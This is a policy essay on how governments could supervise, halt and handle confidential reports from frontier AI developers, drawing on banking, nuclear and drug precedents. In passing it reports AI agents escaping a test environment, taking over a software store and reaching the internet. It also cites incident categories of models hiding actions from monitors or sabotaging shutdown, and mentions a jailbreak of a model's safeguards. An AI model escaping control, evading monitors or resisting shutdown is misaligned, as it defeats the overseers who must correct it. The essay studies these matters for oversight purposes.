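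But officials who can only grant or withdraw permission struggle to deal with modest breaches. Tarullo recounts that the Comptroller of the Currency could at first do little to a national bank that broke the law except close it. The FDIC could originally do little except end a bank's deposit insurance. Closing a bank over a modest breach would have cut off credit to its borrowers, so officials often took no action. In 1966 Congress let the agencies order banks to stop unsafe practices and remove the managers responsible, and in 1978 it let them impose fines.

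Banks also need approval for mergers and new branches. Mergers are often urgent, so a bank with an application pending may fix a supervisor's complaints much faster, according to Tarullo. A developer with a release date would be in a similar position if it needed an official's consent.

### From a question to an order

Bank, nuclear and drug regulators can all increase the pressure in stages.

| Stage | US bank | US reactor | US drug trial |
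|---|---|---|---|
| Question | An examiner asks for any record | An inspector asks on site, or the NRC demands a sworn answer | A reviewer asks for more data |
| Criticism | A matter requiring attention, or an informal agreement | A graded finding, or a notice of violation | Written comments on the trial |
| Order | An order to stop a practice, limits on growth, fines, removal of managers | An order to change how the plant operates, or fines | A clinical hold |
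| Loss of permission | The end of deposit insurance, or receivership | A suspended or revoked licence | The end of permission to run the trial, or refusal to approve the drug |

Most disputes end at the first two stages because the firm knows the later ones could follow. Suppose an AI developer could fix a weakness for $100 million, including the cost of a delayed release. A certain fine of $1 million wouldn't make the fix worthwhile. If officials could also suspend the model, which would cost the company $1 billion, the fix would be worthwhile once the company put the chance of suspension at 10%. But if officials had never suspended anything, the company might put the chance at 1% and leave the weakness unfixed.

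Regulators therefore have to use their stronger powers occasionally. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators were sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years. From 2018 to 2025 the Federal Reserve forbade Wells Fargo to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, after the bank's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' consent. The bank stayed open, but the order gave its managers a strong financial reason to satisfy their supervisors.

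Withdrawing permission is much slower than withholding it. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on preliminary evidence. A larger trial, reported in 2019, found that the drug didn't work. In October 2020 FDA staff proposed withdrawing the approval, but the company fought the proposal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. An AI regulator that could act only after release might face a similar fight, and the developer could replace the model several times before it ended.

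### What officials can do about an AI model now

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation if, for example, it fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. In New York the maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general enforces these fines in both states. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Several violations would raise the total, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity. But neither law gives an official the power to halt a model.

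An attorney general could also use general consumer protection law to ask a court to forbid a practice, and judges can act within days in an emergency. But the state would have to learn about the practice and show that it was probably illegal. A company that follows its own framework doesn't break California's AI law just by using a risky model internally.

The EU has much stronger powers, which took effect in August 2026. The European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, using its source code if necessary. It can open a "structured dialogue" with the company and make binding any commitments the company offers. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability on the European market, or require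 the company to withdraw or recall it.

A company that ignores a request for information, refuses access to a model or disobeys one of these measures risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. European officials can therefore back their questions with a serious penalty, as bank examiners can. But a developer can put a model on sale without their approval and keep selling it while they investigate. Withdrawing a model from the European market wouldn't necessarily stop the developer's staff in California from using it for research.

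US federal officials depend mostly on cooperation. In June, Mollenkamp of the news service CQ-Roll Call reported that President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The government can also refuse to buy a model, but everyone else can still buy it, and an agency that relies on the model loses by refusing.

Embedded evaluators can't halt anything. *Who Can Say No?* distinguishes between the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and finds that no structure connects the three.

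### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Supervisors of two large banks that collapsed in March 2023 had nearly all the powers that AI officials lack. They also knew about many of the banks' problems.

Silicon Valley Bank had quadrupled in a few years, and its customers were mostly technology companies. According to Tarullo, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. The bank had put much of the money into long-dated bonds, which lose roughly 6% of their value for each percentage point interest rates rise. As rates rose in 2022, it gave up its protection against further rises. It also had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed.

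Supervisors saw problems at the bank but reacted slowly. In July 2022 the bank held too few liquid assets to pass its own stress test. Supervisors seem to have accepted its managers' explanation that the shortfall was "operational" and not real. When the bank's risk models gave unwelcome results, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its business, and supervisors didn't respond quickly or firmly. The bank had 31 supervisory findings open when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review in April 2023. Supervisors had begun preparing an informal agreement with the bank in August 2022 and hadn't finished it by March 2023.

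The automatic triggers that Congress created in 1991 didn't help either. They depend on a bank's reported capital, and the rules let Silicon Valley Bank leave out the fall in value of bonds it hadn't sold. At the end of 2022 it reported $15 billion of equity, but with its bonds at market prices it had minus $3 billion. Officials would have had to act at their own discretion, and they didn't do so in time. On the evening of 9 March the bank told regulators that it expected to lose another $100 billion in deposits the next day, and they closed it in the morning.

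Credit Suisse's supervisor, the Swiss agency FINMA, was more active. By its own account of the crisis, it carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that required action, 113 of them serious. It had also repeatedly brought formal proceedings against the bank. FINMA has no power to impose fines, though it later asked for one. It could withdraw a bank's licence, but doing so to a global bank might have set off the panic that supervision was meant to prevent. When customers fled in March 2023, the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS instead. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 blamed the bank's managers above all, but found FINMA's supervision only partly effective and criticised the relief from capital rules that FINMA had granted the bank in 2017.

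These failures are good evidence that a licence doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't show that the powers are useless. Tarullo reads the broader research as suggesting that supervision has made banks safer overall, but he expects serious supervisory failures to recur even under officials who believe in strict supervision.

Part of his explanation is political. In normal times, few people have a reason to want less lending. When the bank agencies proposed guidance in 2006 on risky commercial property loans, members of Congress from both parties complained at a hearing that the guidance would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans. An AI regulator that ordered a pause during a boom could expect similar complaints from the developer's customers, investors and local politicians.

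American bank supervisors have since lost some of their leverage. Besides the new limits on matters requiring attention, the Federal Reserve changed its rating system for large banks in November 2025. A bank can now count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient, which Tarullo calls somewhat paradoxical. A bank company without that status faces limits on acquisitions and new activities. Silicon Valley Bank's parent lost the status in 2022 over its governance rating, and would probably have kept it under the new rule.

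An AI developer, like Credit Suisse, could become too important to stop. A minister might not dare to shut down a model that hospitals, banks and government offices all depended on. But a regulator could often have the developer put customers back on last year's model, an option bank supervisors lack because a bank can't return to last year's balance sheet. Officials could also leave a public product running and halt only a training run or an internal use, which customers wouldn't notice. These narrower orders are more credible than a shutdown because they would disrupt the public less.

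### Five proposals as of December 2026

Congress has several bills and drafts that would give somebody the authority to stop a model. They differ most in the evidence they demand.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they could stop | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Development, deployment or internal use | A written finding of an "imminent catastrophic risk"; a preliminary determination for a provisional order |
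| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A system's operation, or users' access to it | A determination that a covered incident has already happened |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., if the Commerce Department asks | A model's release or use | A foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes |
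| Jayapal's charter plan | Congress or a new authority for charters; federal officials for individual systems | A company's right to operate, a release, or a running system | The company must show that a high-risk system is safe; the plan sets out no test for shutdown orders |
| A compulsory body modelled on FINRA | The body, under a public agency's review | A member's right to do business | A breach of the body's rules |

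Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the scale used in California's law, roughly 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from help with certain weapons, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from the model escaping control. If such a risk is present or impending, the Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a final one for up to 90. Renewing the order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

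A clinical hold, by contrast, has no expiry date. The 90-day limit protects developers from an official who forgets about them or holds a grudge. It also lets a company wait for an order to lapse without fixing anything, and the Secretary would then have to make the case again.

Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might pay a fine of that size to stay open. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which the company's executives would find harder to dismiss.

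*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to register but not to obtain a licence, although the organisations that check the largest developers would need one. Large developers could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement would cover the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not safety. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

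Those organisations would have wide access to unredacted records and staff, and would report to the government at least every six months. If they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. This would link checking a model to stopping it, which no American law does now. As a useful intermediate step, the bill would also let the attorney general ask a court to make a developer comply with its own safety framework, which could make a published promise to pause enforceable.

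The post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. A model that broke out of its test environment would probably count as a loss of control, so the government would have heard about something like OpenAI's message-board agents if OpenAI had recognised what it was seeing. But the power to stop a model has a much higher threshold, an impending billion-dollar disaster. In early July 2026 an official would have known of agents that had taken over an internal software store and reached the internet. Whether that met the threshold would have been a matter of opinion, and OpenAI would have had good lawyers to argue that it did not.

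The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a covered incident has occurred. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and to report covered incidents within 15 days. Some of these incidents are far less serious than a catastrophe, such as a system hiding its actions from a monitor, sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

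The bill's weak point is that it covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released, and asks whether the bill would have covered it. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents entered somebody else's computers, and Congress could settle the matter by writing that into the bill.

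Anthropic's draft bill would make stopping a model harder still. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a judge, and all other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend one. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten harm on about the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act.

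This draft is narrower than what Amodei argued for in June. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release if testing showed that a model posed "unacceptable risks". He also listed automated AI research as a separate risk to test for, which isn't among the draft's three grounds for a halt. Requiring a judge answers his concern about political favouritism. But an aircraft maker has to satisfy the regulator before it can sell a plane, whereas the draft would require the government to prove its case against a model.

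Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan comes closest to a true licence, but so far it is only a framework, which she released on 1 October without the text of a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and a smaller one would apply to a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could directly trigger an emergency shutdown.

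Having Congress vote every ten years is a bad idea. In the early nineteenth century, American state legislatures granted bank charters one at a time, which encouraged bribery and favours for well-connected applicants. States gradually replaced these votes with general rules that any qualified applicant could meet, and Congress did the same for national banks in 1863. A ten-yearly vote would also be too rare and too drastic to help an examiner get answers in her daily work. The power to refuse a release would help her more, but the framework doesn't yet define an "AI company".

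The last design relies on membership. FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, but its Rule 8210 lets it demand documents and testimony from brokers, and it can bar those who refuse. Brokers comply because they generally have to belong to FINRA to deal with the public. An AI body like the one Demis Hassabis called for in July would have the same power over developers only if a law made them join, because otherwise a developer could leave and carry on training.

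Compulsory membership would in effect be a licence controlled by a private organisation. American courts have begun to object to that arrangement. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. An AI body might therefore be able to set standards and collect reports quickly, but have to wait for a public agency's review before it could shut a developer down.

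None of the five is close to becoming law. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the timing of any law uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Ted Lieu, the Kill Switch Act's sponsor, wants it passed before the old Congress ends on 3 January.

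### The case against licensing

A licence may protect large companies from smaller competitors that are less able to afford lawyers and compliance staff. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have tried to avoid this by applying the heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and spares start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

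High thresholds spare small companies the burden of regulation only until they grow large enough to challenge the leaders. But the best-known warning from banking, the fall in new US banks after the financial crisis, is weaker evidence against regulation than it looks. More than 100 new banks opened in a typical year before the crisis, and only seven opened in total from 2009 to 2013. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy explained at least three-quarters of the fall, which leaves at most a quarter due to regulation. A company that can spend $10 billion on AI can also probably afford to apply for a licence.

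A harder objection is that officials have no agreed measure of safety to license against. Aviation regulators can compare a new aircraft with detailed written standards. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. An AI regulator with a veto but no standard might refuse everything, approve everything, or favour companies the government likes.

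Supporters of approval can cite Frances Kelsey's review of thalidomide at the FDA. In 1960 the agency had no settled rules for what a good drug trial looked like, and the law didn't yet require proof that a drug worked, but she could still see that the applicant, Merrell, hadn't answered her questions. An AI regulator could start with the same power to delay an incomplete application, which wouldn't require it to quantify the danger. A developer would notify the regulator and wait 30 days before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company. Officials could extend the wait only if the file was incomplete, for example because the developer hadn't tested whether the model could fool its monitors or had refused to hand over the logs.

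This would give force to requests for information, which is what a reporting system most needs, and courts could check whether a document was really missing. But officials could keep asking for one more test, so the law would need to list the required contents and limit extensions. Waiting helped Kelsey because thousands of Europeans were already taking thalidomide, whereas if nobody else is using an AI model, a delay produces only the evidence that further testing can find. A developer that had answered every question could also go ahead with a model that worried the officials, unless they had a separate power to stop it.

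Critics also warn that strict rules would drive development abroad. Approval advocates reply that a government can require permission to sell a model in its market, wherever the company trained it, as it does with imported drugs. This works well for products, because few developers would give up American or European customers, but badly for a model that a foreign company uses only for its own research. Moving is also slow and expensive for a developer whose data centres are already in the United States, though new data centres could be built elsewhere.

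Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest case. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop a system and cut off its users, but a developer can't do either for copies running on other people's computers, and it can't recall the weights. A licence could bind the developer before it publishes the weights, and a law could restrict the companies that host large models afterwards. But if the developer is abroad and has never applied to the regulator, officials may not learn of the model until it is public, when there is nobody they can order to withdraw it.

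## National security interests in the reports and the developers

No American AI law lets an official take a model off the market, but in June 2026 the federal government used export controls to force one off. The episode began with a confidential report about a dangerous capability, so it gives some idea of how the government might respond to another such report.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a way its researchers had found to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials. On Friday the government phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. That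 evening the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, from using the models, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the threat. Amazon's finding looks minor. Its researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tried could write the same code. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta and read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed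 "way out of line" with the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for not taking the finding seriously. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a filter for the researchers' technique.

Officials moved faster than most supervisors would, and they changed course within three weeks. But a bank would have learned which of its practices an examiner objected to. Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger because they depend on a user's nationality. As written, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out the British government testers who had helped check its safeguards.

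Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews and expressly doesn't authorise a compulsory licence. After Fable 5, an official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration.

### Four interests besides safety

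A government has interests in a developer's report beyond learning whether the company is safe, which would be an ideal supervisor's only reason to read it. The government buys AI systems, wants its country's developers to stay ahead of foreign ones, may want the reported capabilities for itself, and has to keep the report from spies. It has some of these interests in banking, nuclear power and drugs too.

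| The state's role | Reactors | Banks | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The navy buys reactors but runs them outside the NRC's authority | The Treasury sells its debt through the largest banks | Public insurance and emergency stockpiles pay for many drugs |
| Backer of national firms | Helps to sell American reactors abroad | Wants a strong financial centre | Funds research |
| User of what it licenses or reads about | Makes material for weapons in a civilian reactor | Traces money through banks' reports on their customers | Little |
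| Guard of the information | Security clearances and special legal categories | Confidentiality rules aimed mostly at the public | Trade-secret rules |

Nuclear power is the closest precedent because it grew out of a weapons programme. Most American power reactors use a type of design first developed for submarines. Since 2003 a commercial reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee has made tritium for nuclear weapons under an NRC licence.

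Nuclear law has its own categories for dangerous information. As the government reads the law, Restricted Data, which includes weapon designs, is secret from the moment somebody creates it. Anyone who sees it must have a security clearance. Safeguards Information, such as the details of a plant's guards and alarms, is unclassified, but its readers must need it for their work and pass a background check.

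Banks block payments to people under sanctions and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and law enforcement agencies can use those reports. The reports describe a bank's customers, whereas an AI developer's report may describe a weapon that the reader could use. The FDA rarely faces this problem because few drug files would be useful to a spy agency.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how the state's interest as a customer can conflict with safety. In February 2026 Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk after Amodei refused to back down over his concern that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).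 The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. During the summer a federal judge in California had ruled against a parallel designation and found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism.

The appeals court relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent it from doing some tasks. The court accepted that the company might have noble intentions but said the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." An AI supervisor would probably ask a developer to prove that it could impose such restrictions. If the Pentagon could read the answer, a developer that described its controls fully would be giving a dissatisfied customer evidence to use against it. There is no public sign that the Pentagon used a confidential safety report against Anthropic, but a developer's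 lawyers would consider the possibility.

A new federal body now supports the aim of staying ahead of China. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In the White House accord five days earlier, the companies had also promised to try to stop their AI from hacking other systems.

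The force has until about the start of February 2027, 120 days in all, to report. It will examine how AI breaches and other incidents are now reported, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The American rules on incident reports may therefore be developed under an intelligence chief and an official from the department that blacklisted Anthropic.

Clayton believes that "the risk of not being first is high" and that a country in the lead can deal with the dangers better, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He may be right about the second point, but the belief gives him a reason to discount any report that would slow an American developer. In an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he also compared AI with aviation, where he said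 the government promoted the industry and its safety together. Aviation is an awkward example for him, since Congress took away the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote air travel in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, because that duty seemed to conflict with safety.

President Biden's administration combined these aims before Trump's did. The full title of the memorandum Biden issued in October 2024, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, also mentions using AI for national security and making it safe.

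The National Security Agency (NSA) has the most obvious use for a report about a cyberattack capability, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. Under the June order, its director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The NSA's deputy director has said the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency also helped write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing, which include notifying the government (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

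The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a developer's model. The White House finished the testing framework by the beginning of August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the NSA may keep what it learns for its own operations.

That worry has a precedent. According to Microsoft, hackers stole from the NSA a method of attacking a flaw in Windows. They published it in April 2017, and within a month other criminals had built it into WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many computers still lacked it. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when the agency found it, those hospitals would have had much longer to install the fix.

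### One report about a cyberattack capability

Suppose that in a week of tests, a developer's unreleased model finds 40 unknown flaws in the equipment that controls electricity substations and writes working attacks for 12 of them. Nobody has been harmed, so California's law probably wouldn't require an incident report. But suppose also that Congress has created a federal supervisor with banking-style confidentiality rules, and the developer sends it everything from the tests.

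Under the banking rules, the supervisor's examiners could read the whole report, but the public could not. The rules would not settle which other agencies could read it, because bank supervisors have discretion to share their files within the government. The NSA could argue for access on the grounds that nobody understands such attacks better. The Energy Department would want access to protect the grid, and members of Congress would want to know about the incident too. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), a bill called the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and committees when it receives a report of a serious incident.

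Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials may classify information only if the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls it, and only if they expect its disclosure to damage national security. Test records written by the developer's staff don't meet the first condition, however dangerous their contents. Once the supervisor has a copy, officials could probably classify the copy. They would almost certainly classify the model's score on the government's own secret tests.

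Officials would have less power over the original findings on the developer's servers. They could use export controls again, but that might keep the findings from the foreign engineers who know how to fix the model. Congress could instead copy the rule for Restricted Data and make such findings secret from the start. In 1979 the government used that rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author had relied on public sources. It dropped the case after about six months, when another publication printed similar material. Researchers worldwide publish ways to get more out of AI models, and under such a rule American researchers would have to guess which of their discoveries were illegal to discuss.

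Safeguards Information is a better model. A developer could show the report to any employee who needed it and had passed a background check. Congress could open the category to foreign engineers, who can rarely get an American security clearance.

Whether the supervisor could warn anyone else would depend on the part of the report.

| Part of the report | Who needs it | How the supervisor could share it |
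|---|---|---|
| The fact that a current model can attack substations | Other developers, grid operators, allied governments | An unclassified warning that doesn't name the developer |
| The 40 flaws | The makers of the equipment, then its users | Private notice to each maker, then publication after a repair |
| The prompts that bring out the ability | Developers with similar models | Notice to named people who have passed a check |
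| The 12 working attacks | A few testers | Inspection on the developer's premises |
| The government's test score | The supervisor and the agency that ran the test | Classified channels only |

The warning in the first row can go out within hours only if someone writes it as a separate, unclassified document. Intelligence agencies already do this with a tearline, a short version kept separate from the secret details. If the supervisor classified the whole report first and edited it later, each agency that had contributed a secret would want to approve the edit.

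The 40 flaws could go to the clearinghouse that the June order sets up, led by the Treasury, to confirm software flaws and coordinate their repair. The NSA also has a role in the clearinghouse and might ask to keep one of the 12 attacks for use abroad. The government has for years had a formal process for such choices, in which several agencies weigh the value of an attack against the danger of leaving the flaw open. AI strengthens the case for repair because after one model finds a flaw, another may soon find it too. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models found everything that Fable 5 had found for Amazon, although those flaws were simple.

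Warning allies would take more preparation. Australia heard about the Medicare breach from OpenAI, and a foreign government shouldn't have to rely on a company's email. American law already lets bank supervisors share confidential information with foreign supervisors who agree to protect it, so Congress could give an AI supervisor the same power. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed that if a reactor accident might affect another country, they would tell it when, where and how the accident happened, but they need not share the reactor's design. The same kind of information about an AI incident would be enough for the first row of the table. The agreement doesn't require governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and they would surely want the same exception for military AI.

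Even rivals can check limited facts about each other. *Who Can Say No?* cites the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union admitted inspectors to each other's missile sites. Some of those inspectors spent years at factory gates measuring what came out, so they could detect a banned missile leaving without learning how to build one. AI has no equivalent of the factory gate, because a model can be copied and sent out over a network.

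Secrecy could also prevent a developer from reporting fully to foreign regulators. If it sold the substation model in Europe, the EU's Code of Practice would require a detailed report to the AI Office. The developer couldn't legally include the classified American score, although European officials might consider it the most important fact about the model.

### Keeping reports away from spies and other agencies

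Hackers have obtained companies' confidential information from regulators. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had got into its systems. They took documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine and later leaked some of them after altering parts. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had read staff emails containing highly sensitive information about the condition of banks. JPMorgan and BNY reportedly stopped sending it some information electronically. A breach at a regulator can therefore expose what companies have reported and make them less willing to report in future.

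Examiners could limit the damage by working on the developer's premises, where they could run the 12 attacks on the company's machines and leave with only their notes and conclusions. To detect any later changes to the evidence, they could take a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered even one character. The company would also have to keep the files, because a deleted file can't be reconstructed from its hash.

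On-site examination has drawbacks. The developer can see what examiners open and work out what worries them. Examiners comparing two developers would have to travel between them and rely on memory and notes. Thieves could also still steal the material from the developer's own systems, although on-site examination avoids creating a second target.

Secret government tests make confidential reporting harder. The test and the model have to run on the same computers, but the NSA doesn't want developers to see its tests, and developers don't want the NSA to copy their models. The two sides could use locked machines at the developer's site that neither could open alone. The machines would release only the score, then erase everything else. A frontier model needs so much hardware that each test would tie up expensive machines, but this still seems better than sending the model's weights to a government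 building.

Staff with security clearances could read both the developer's report and the intelligence about who might want to steal it. But clearances can take many months, and requiring them would exclude most foreign experts from a field already short of examiners. Cleared staff must also submit much of what they later write for government review, which would discourage researchers who value publishing. Clearances don't stop every leak either. Edward Snowden had one when he took documents from the NSA in 2013. So a supervisor should require clearances only for the few people who handle government secrets, and ordinary background checks for everyone else.

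Background checks should cover senior people at the companies too, because spies target people as well as computers. In November 2026 Nvidia's board began investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted the company's chief executive, according to Lau and colleagues.

The most important remedy is to separate the supervisor from the customer, and nuclear power is again the example. The Atomic Energy Commission built weapons, promoted civilian reactors and regulated those reactors. Critics said it went easy on the reactors it promoted, and in 1974 Congress split it up, giving regulation to the NRC and weapons and research to another agency.

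By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model. Commerce already tests models, enforces export controls and helps American companies sell abroad. According to Lau and colleagues, by May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that when the controls on Fable 5 ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model and to strengthen American leadership in AI. An FDA reviewer wouldn't normally cite national leadership as a reason to approve a drug.

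An independent supervisor would have fewer experts than the NSA at first, and might take longer to recognise an attack that the NSA would spot at once. It could borrow NSA specialists, as long as they worked under its orders and couldn't take files back to the NSA. They would still remember what they had read, so the law would also need to limit what other agencies may do with the supervisor's information.

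Similar limits already exist in finance. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury secretly obtained records from SWIFT, the network that carries messages between banks, to trace terrorists' money. Under a 2010 agreement with the EU, the Treasury may search European records only for that purpose, and independent overseers can block a search. An AI law could similarly let the NSA use a developer's report to defend networks but not to attack them, and bar the Pentagon from using it in a contract dispute. The law would need an exception for an attack already under way.

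These limits would be hard to check, because an intelligence agency could say that it found a flaw itself. The supervisor could keep a dated log of every flaw it passes on, and an inspector general with the right clearances could compare the log with the agency's operations. The agency would probably resist, because it would have to open some of its most secret files to the inspector general.

Some of the secrecy is also unnecessary. De Mooy points out that American export rules have long published the technical thresholds that trigger a review, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stay secret. The White House could do the same for AI by naming the cyber abilities that make a model covered. Attackers would learn little from such a list, and developers could tell in advance whether the government would expect to see their models.
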